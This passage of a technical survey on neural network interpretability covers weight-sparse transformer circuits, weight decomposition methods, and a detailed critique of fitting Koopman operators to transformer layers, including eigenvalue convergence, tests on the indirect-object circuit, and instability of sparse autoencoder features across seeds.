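### Networks with most of their weights set to zero

A different approach is to train networks that are easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, or dense, transformers with the same overall loss.

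One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit needs only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The model then predicts the matching mark.

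Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a longer list would lower this average, and predicted that the model would make mistakes on long nested lists. The model did make these mistakes, as did dense models of similar ability.

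Gao and colleagues studied three of these circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The sparse models are also extremely inefficient to train and run, and at a fixed total size, making them sparser makes them less capable. The researchers struggled to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and thought such models were unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They also trained sparse models to imitate the internal steps of dense ones, but described those results as preliminary.

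Small circuits don't guarantee that each weight has a simple role across all the text a model processes. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether weights have such roles by asking a language model to write a short rule for when each weight matters, then switching the weight off except where the rule applied. To pass, the rule had to restore at least 75% of the weight's contribution, and the opposite rule no more than 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text and keep working on new text.

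| Model | Nonzero weights that passed |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model of Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories, same architecture | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helped, but most of the nonzero weights still failed the test. The test is limited too, since knowing when a weight matters doesn't tell us what it does.

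### Reading the weights of existing models

Two methods from 2026 read the weights of models that were not trained to be sparse. Both split weight matrices into simpler components and aim to identify the role of each one. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (October 2026) does this for a language model, including its attention layers, which had been difficult to handle with earlier methods. According to the paper, the method will probably need further improvement for larger models.

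In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied a related method to Qwen-3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights. A matrix can be split up in many ways, so they required each component to read or write particular features in the model's activations. They used the components to trace known mechanisms, such as one that picks the right name to complete a sentence, and to edit the model's behaviour. Weights can therefore be informative even in a fairly large model, but this method relies on activations to choose among the possible decompositions.

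### The five tests

Whether a person can simulate a model by hand depends more on its size than on its type. Anyone who knows what the addition network learned can predict its answers by adding two numbers, and a person could work through the nine connections of the string circuit. Nobody could work through the lender's linear model with 5,000 inputs or a scattering classifier with 38,880 weights. However, each readable circuit covers only one narrow task, and no one can simulate a whole language model from its weights.

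Spectral models that are linear in their raw inputs have a proven advantage in answering questions about individual decisions with little computation. Finding a circuit doesn't remove the worst-case difficulty of those questions for networks in general. Wu and colleagues used an explanation to determine how accurate a network is about three times as fast as trying every input, but only for networks that fit the explanation.

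Neither type of model can safely be read as a description of the world. The bracket circuit averages over the preceding text, but Python's rules for nested lists involve no averaging. Similarly, a large weight on a spectral coefficient may only cancel noise.

A fixed basis improves identifiability, but spectral models lose this advantage once training chooses the components. Researchers have measured how often SAE features reappear across 96 runs, but Kiruluta and Burity reported no such check for the waves in their captioning model. The permutation networks fall in between, because the theory narrows the possible representations but the seed can affect which ones a network uses.

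Researchers can predict the effects of changes to deep networks surprisingly well. Removing ten directions destroyed the addition network's ability to add, as the Fourier account predicted, and the bracket circuit helped researchers find a new kind of error. Some spectral models have passed similar tests, including Oyallon and colleagues' scattering network. But there is less causal evidence for the captioning model's surfboard atom than for the addition network's five frequencies.

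## Does the Koopman spectrum of a transformer explain what it computes?

Researchers can apply operator methods to deep networks as well as use them as an alternative. A transformer updates its residual stream, the vector it carries at each token position, one layer at a time. We can therefore treat the layers as time steps and fit a Koopman model to them. Aswani, Jabari and Shafique (2026), in *Representing Neural Network Layers as Linear Operations via Koopman Operator Theory*, write that a linear view makes understanding and controlling networks "much more approachable". Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, tested how far this is true for language models. Their eigenvalue estimates became more consistent with more data, but the modes were a poor guide to what the model was doing.

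### Layers as time steps

Let x be the residual stream at one token position as it enters a layer. The layer first adds u, the output of its attention heads, which brings in information from other positions. It then adds the output of its MLP, m:

x_next = x + u + m(x + u)

Dhor and Chen treat u as an outside input, like the force of the wind on an aircraft. They choose a list of observables Ψ(x) and fit two matrices, A and B, so that

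Ψ(x_next) ≈ AΨ(x) + Bu

This is EDMD with an extra term for the input. Their main dictionary usually had 32 observables. Some were principal components of the residual stream, and others were sinusoids of random combinations of its entries, which let the fit capture some of the MLP's nonlinearity. They also reduced the attention output to its 64 main directions, because the largest model's attention output has 4,096 numbers and using them all would have left only about 1.5 samples per fitted parameter.

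In a Koopman model of a transformer, an eigenvalue of 1.1 means that the component along its eigenvector grows by 10% from one layer to the next. In an ordinary Koopman model that growth continues, because the same operator applies at every step, but a transformer's layers have different weights. When Dhor and Chen fitted one matrix to all the layers of GPT-2 small, the relative error on new data was 0.433, compared with 0.263 for separate matrices, so they fitted each layer separately. An eigenvector of one layer's matrix need not be an eigenvector of the next layer's, so an eigenvalue describes only a single step.

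### What the theorem guarantees

Dhor and Chen prove that, with a large enough number of samples M, the error in the estimated eigenvalues is at most a constant divided by √M. They also prove that no other method can improve on this rate. The only ambiguity is the order of the eigenvalues, which has no meaning.

The main assumptions are:

- The dictionary is closed, with the attention output allowed as an extra linear term.
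- The attention output varies in every direction and is uncorrelated with the observables.
- Extreme values are rare.
- A has a full set of eigenvectors, and they are not too close to parallel.

The proof has three steps. Averages over M samples have errors proportional to 1/√M. Least squares turns these into errors of the same order in A. An error in A can then move an eigenvalue by at most κ times its size, where κ is the condition number of the eigenvector matrix. κ is 1 for a normal matrix with orthonormal eigenvectors and rises as the eigenvectors become more nearly parallel. For GPT-2 small, Dhor and Chen measured a κ of about 79, so an error of 0.001 in the matrix could move an eigenvalue by up to 0.079.

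Eigenvectors are much harder to estimate when their eigenvalues are nearly equal, as with principal components of similar variance, and some eigenvalues in these models were only about 0.003 apart. Dhor and Chen calculate that the theorem's guarantee for GPT-2 small requires about 10 million samples for the eigenvalues and 6.4 × 10¹⁶ for the eigenvectors. These figures are rough because the formula includes an unknown constant, but the researchers had only 400,000 samples. In practice, the theorem therefore doesn't guarantee accurate eigenvectors, which a person would need to interpret an eigenvalue.

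The first assumption is also only approximately true. The main dictionary left a relative error of 0.30 for GPT-2 small, 0.18 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.15 for Qwen3-8B-Base. This error biases the eigenvalues, and more data can't remove the bias.

The spectrum depends on both the model and the dictionary. Changing the basis within a dictionary leaves the eigenvalues the same, but a dictionary that spans different functions can give different eigenvalues. The theorem therefore supports a narrower claim than Dhor and Chen's description of the spectrum as "model-intrinsic".

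### Do the eigenvalues converge?

Nobody knows the true eigenvalues for a real language model, so Dhor and Chen measured consistency instead. They split their samples into halves from different documents, estimated the eigenvalues from each half, matched them up and recorded the largest difference. An exponent of −0.5 means that this difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√M. The control dictionary in the table consists of random directions. The last column follows from the exponents for the main dictionary.

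| Model | Exponent, main dictionary | Exponent, random directions | Data needed to halve the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | −0.286 ± 0.007 | −0.290 ± 0.011 | 11 times as much |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.329 ± 0.024 | −0.240 ± 0.025 | 8 times as much |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | −0.506 ± 0.031 | −0.406 ± 0.030 | 4 times as much |

The two halves came to agree more closely on every model, but only Qwen matched the predicted rate. Dhor and Chen point out that even this result depends on using the largest difference. The exponent was −0.338 for the median difference and −0.375 for the mean. Qwen also reached the predicted rate with about a quarter of the samples the theory requires, while GPT-2 small with random directions converged slowly despite having three times the required number.

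Convergence was faster with smaller dictionaries. On GPT-2 small, the exponent was −0.504 with 8 observables and −0.239 with 128. The researchers ruled out three explanations for the slow convergence, including extreme values and correlations within documents. The evidence favours a fourth explanation, that most of the fits had too little data for the theoretical rate to appear, although the Qwen results don't follow this pattern.

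Agreement between estimates from two halves of the data is also weaker evidence than agreement with the truth. In the example with an endless row of coins, the two estimates would agree ever more closely on an eigenvalue of 0, which is wrong.

The eigenvalues also depend on the choice of model. A layer calculates its attention output partly from x, so u is not strictly an outside input. When Dhor and Chen removed the part of u that the observables could predict, the eigenvalues moved by 5 to 9 times their typical difference between two halves of the data. Two reasonable models therefore give clearly different eigenvalues, and more data won't show which model to prefer. Dhor and Chen report both results and leave the question open.

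The largest eigenvalue did seem to have a simple meaning. When the researchers added the logarithm of the residual stream's length to the dictionary, this eigenvalue roughly matched the growth in that length from layer to layer. It implied growth of 13.7% per layer for GPT-2 small, 10.7% for Gemma and 29.1% for Qwen, compared with measured growth of 11.1%, 7.7% and 32.6%. It isn't obvious why they should match, though. If a length grows by a fixed factor, its logarithm rises by a fixed amount, which by itself would give an eigenvalue of 1. Even a perfect match would reveal nothing about what the model is computing.

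### A test on a known circuit

Dhor and Chen used a task called indirect-object identification to test whether the modes explain any computation. Given "After Ana and Tom left the office, Tom sent a letter to", the model should continue with "Ana", the person who receives the letter. Earlier researchers had traced how GPT-2 small does this. Some attention heads detect the repeated name, Tom, others steer attention away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. This is one of the best-understood circuits in any language model, so a useful set of modes should pick out at least part of it.

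Dhor and Chen first checked whether the modes aligned with the directions in which these heads write to the residual stream. They used a dictionary of 128 observables at layer 9 and aimed for an alignment score of 0.8. For the name-mover heads, even 96 of the 128 modes scored only 0.260, compared with 0.125 for random directions. The other head types scored slightly higher, at about 0.3.

They then removed some directions from the residual stream and measured the effect over 4,096 prompts. Before the removal, the model's score for the correct name was 3.23 higher than its score for the wrong one, or odds of about 25 to 1. The table shows how much of that difference disappeared. The modes they removed were the ones that contributed most to the difference.

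| Directions removed | 8 directions | 32 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 60% | 67% |
| Koopman modes | 25% | 41% |
| Random directions | At most 7% | At most 7% |

Removing eight principal components reduced the odds to between 3 and 4 to 1, while removing eight modes left them at about 11 to 1. The modes clearly matter more than random directions, but principal component analysis, a much simpler and older method, would be better for finding or controlling this behaviour.

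The modes describe observables, so the researchers had to translate them back into directions in the residual stream. The fit they used had a typical error of 23%, so this step may account for some of the modes' disadvantage against principal components. Principal components also capture as much variance as possible, so removing them takes away more of the activation than removing most other directions would. Their larger effect therefore doesn't show that they explain the circuit.

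The most serious problem with the modes is that their selection was unstable. When Dhor and Chen repeated the analysis on independent samples, the subspaces spanned by the 16 most important modes had a median agreement of only 0.290, where 1 means they are identical. A researcher who identified those modes as the circuit would probably identify a rather different set after analysing more text. This instability is consistent with the very large number of samples that the theorem requires for eigenvectors.

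### Variance and transport

Dhor and Chen attribute the difference between modes and principal components to non-normality, since orthogonal principal components can't match the eigenvectors of a non-normal matrix.

The earlier matrix A with rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.8), whose eigenvectors (1, 0) and (10, −1) are nearly parallel, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose independent random inputs of variance 1 push both of its quantities at every step. The covariance matrix S then settles at the value where S = ASAᵀ + I, where I is the identity matrix. Solving this gives

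```
S  ≈   95.1   7.9
        7.9   2.8
```

The second quantity feeds into the first, so nearly all the variance builds up in the first. The leading principal component is 5 degrees from (1, 0), close to an eigenvector. The other principal component must be perpendicular to it, so it is 79 degrees from the nearest eigenvector.

A step only rescales an eigenvector, so Dhor and Chen describe modes as directions that carry information across layers, and principal components as directions that encode it within a layer. The condition number κ is about 20 in the two-quantity example, and they measured 79 for GPT-2 small, 38 for Gemma and 495 for Qwen, so all three fits are strongly non-normal. They conclude that "the identifiable object and the legible object are not the same object".

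This goes further than the theorem, which compares two sets of directions and doesn't cover legibility. The theorem also applies to an idealised system with random inputs and eigenvalues with magnitude below 1, whereas the experiment used principal components of real activations. Dhor and Chen acknowledge that the theorem suggests a mechanism but doesn't model the experiment exactly or predict which set of directions will be more useful.

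If modes carry information across layers, they should become more useful for predicting layers further ahead. Dhor and Chen tested this by projecting the residual stream at one layer onto 8 to 64 directions and predicting the whole residual stream at a later layer from those projections. They scaled the prediction error so that the best possible directions score 0 and random directions score 1. The error was 0.48 higher for modes than for principal components when predicting the next layer, but only 0.12 higher nine layers ahead.

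The advantage of principal components shrank steadily over longer distances but never reversed. Dhor and Chen also removed directions in two experiments to look for a reversal, but neither was conclusive, and they suspect that GPT-2 small's 12 layers are too few. There is no evidence yet of a task on which the modes do better.

Their theory also includes a formula for how a change at one layer should affect later layers. Testing it would show whether the fitted model predicts the results of interventions, but they leave that test for future work. The formula applies the same matrix at every layer, and their measurements suggest that this is inaccurate.

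### Sparse autoencoders and random seeds

Dhor and Chen use the same framework to explain why SAEs often learn different features from different random seeds. SAE training doesn't encourage features to form a closed dictionary, and without closure the theorem doesn't apply. But this doesn't prove that the lack of closure causes the instability.

The researchers measured closure by the error of a linear model that predicted each dictionary's values one layer later. The comparison used only 32 of each SAE's 16,000 to 65,000 features. With the most frequently active features, the SAEs' error was 2.1 to 3.4 times the main dictionary's, and larger than the error for random directions. With the features whose activity varied most, it was typically only 0.7 times the main dictionary's. The result therefore applies to particular selections of features, not to SAEs in general. Before running the full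 comparison, Dhor and Chen had predicted that SAEs would do worst and the main dictionary best in at least 80% of cases, but this happened in only 49% of the 75 cases.

They also trained new SAEs on GPT-2 small with a penalty for features that weren't closed. These are the results for SAEs that kept 32 features active at a time:

| Measure | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between eigenvalues from two halves of the data | 0.0170 | 0.0101 |
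| Similarity of features from different seeds | 0.526 | 0.428 |
| Share of activation variance not reproduced | 22.2% | 25.5% |
| Share of features in use | 77% | 58% |

The penalty made the eigenvalues 41% more consistent, which supports the idea that closure matters for the spectrum. But the features, which are the part people try to interpret, became less consistent between seeds. A stronger penalty left only 4% of the features in use.

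A third application was a test of whether two models work in the same way. The test classifies two models as different if their spectra differ by more than the spectra from two halves of a single model's data. It separated all 36 pairings of models from different families. Dhor and Chen then applied it to three copies of Pythia-160M that differed only in their random starting weights, and it separated all 9 of those pairings too. The closest pair differed by 4.6 times the threshold.

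Some of this difference comes from the method, because each model has its own dictionary and the dictionaries aren't exactly closed. The copies may also have learned different computations, as the networks that multiply permutations sometimes do, and the test can't distinguish the two explanations. The distances are still somewhat informative, since by one measure pairs of copies at the middle layer typically differed by 3.9 times the threshold, and pairs from different families by 9.2 times. Dhor and Chen suggest using the distance between copies as the threshold in future.

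### Other linear models of transformers

Other researchers have found that linear models can predict a transformer's activations quite accurately. In *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, Kayal and Dashti (2026) fitted one linear operator to all the layers of Qwen2.5-3B for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The operators predicted each layer's residual stream from the previous layer's with an average error of 18%. Much of this accuracy comes from each layer changing the residual stream only a little. On five of the subjects, the operators' error was 19%, while predicting no change gave an error of 24.5%.

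The fit explained about 99% of the variance in the middle layers but none at the first layer. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) also describes individual middle layers as nearly linear. But a small error in predicting activations can matter a great deal if the unexplained part determines which word the model chooses.

Kayal and Dashti used the subspace spanned by the 50 strongest modes as a "fingerprint" of each subject. They calculated fingerprints separately from two halves of the questions. For 97% of subjects, the fingerprint from one half was closest to the same subject's fingerprint from the other half, compared with 2% by chance. For 72% of subjects, the nearest other subject was in the same broad category, such as science or humanities, compared with 24% by chance. Econometrics and computer security were both close to machine learning, which may mean that the model processes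 quantitative subjects similarly.

These fingerprints are reproducible, but they may have little to do with Koopman modes. Using all 100 modes worked about as well as using 50, and the subspace spanned by all 100 doesn't depend on the eigenvectors, since any invertible mixture of the same vectors spans the same subspace. Principal components might therefore work equally well. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they didn't make this comparison or change the model to see whether it relies on the modes.

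Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026) compared modes with principal components in *DMDIntel*. They treated successive words, instead of layers, as time steps, and used the modes to find the words that most influenced a model's classification of a text. They report that their method performs far better than principal components, but the margins were small. It found between 2 percentage points fewer and 7 points more of the words that GPT-4.1 had listed as important than principal components did. These lists also show only which words seem important to GPT-4.1, and the classifier may have used different ones.

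A more direct test is to hide the chosen words and see how much the classifier's accuracy falls. In 7 of the 9 comparisons that Joshi and colleagues report, accuracy fell further when they hid the words chosen with principal components. As in the test on names, the older method was usually better at finding what affected the model's behaviour.

Linear descriptions can be easier to interpret if they apply to only one input. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a way to find, for any input, a linear map that reproduces a language model's output exactly. In one example, where the model predicted the word "most", the leading singular vectors of the later layers were clearly related to that word. But each map is exact only for its own input, so we can't use it to predict what the model will do with a different sentence.

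Some uses of a spectrum don't require interpreting the modes. *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (2026) fits a separate operator to each layer to warn that training may become unstable. For this, an engineer mainly needs to know whether signals grow or shrink as they pass through the layers, and eigenvalues can help show that even if nobody knows what the signals represent.
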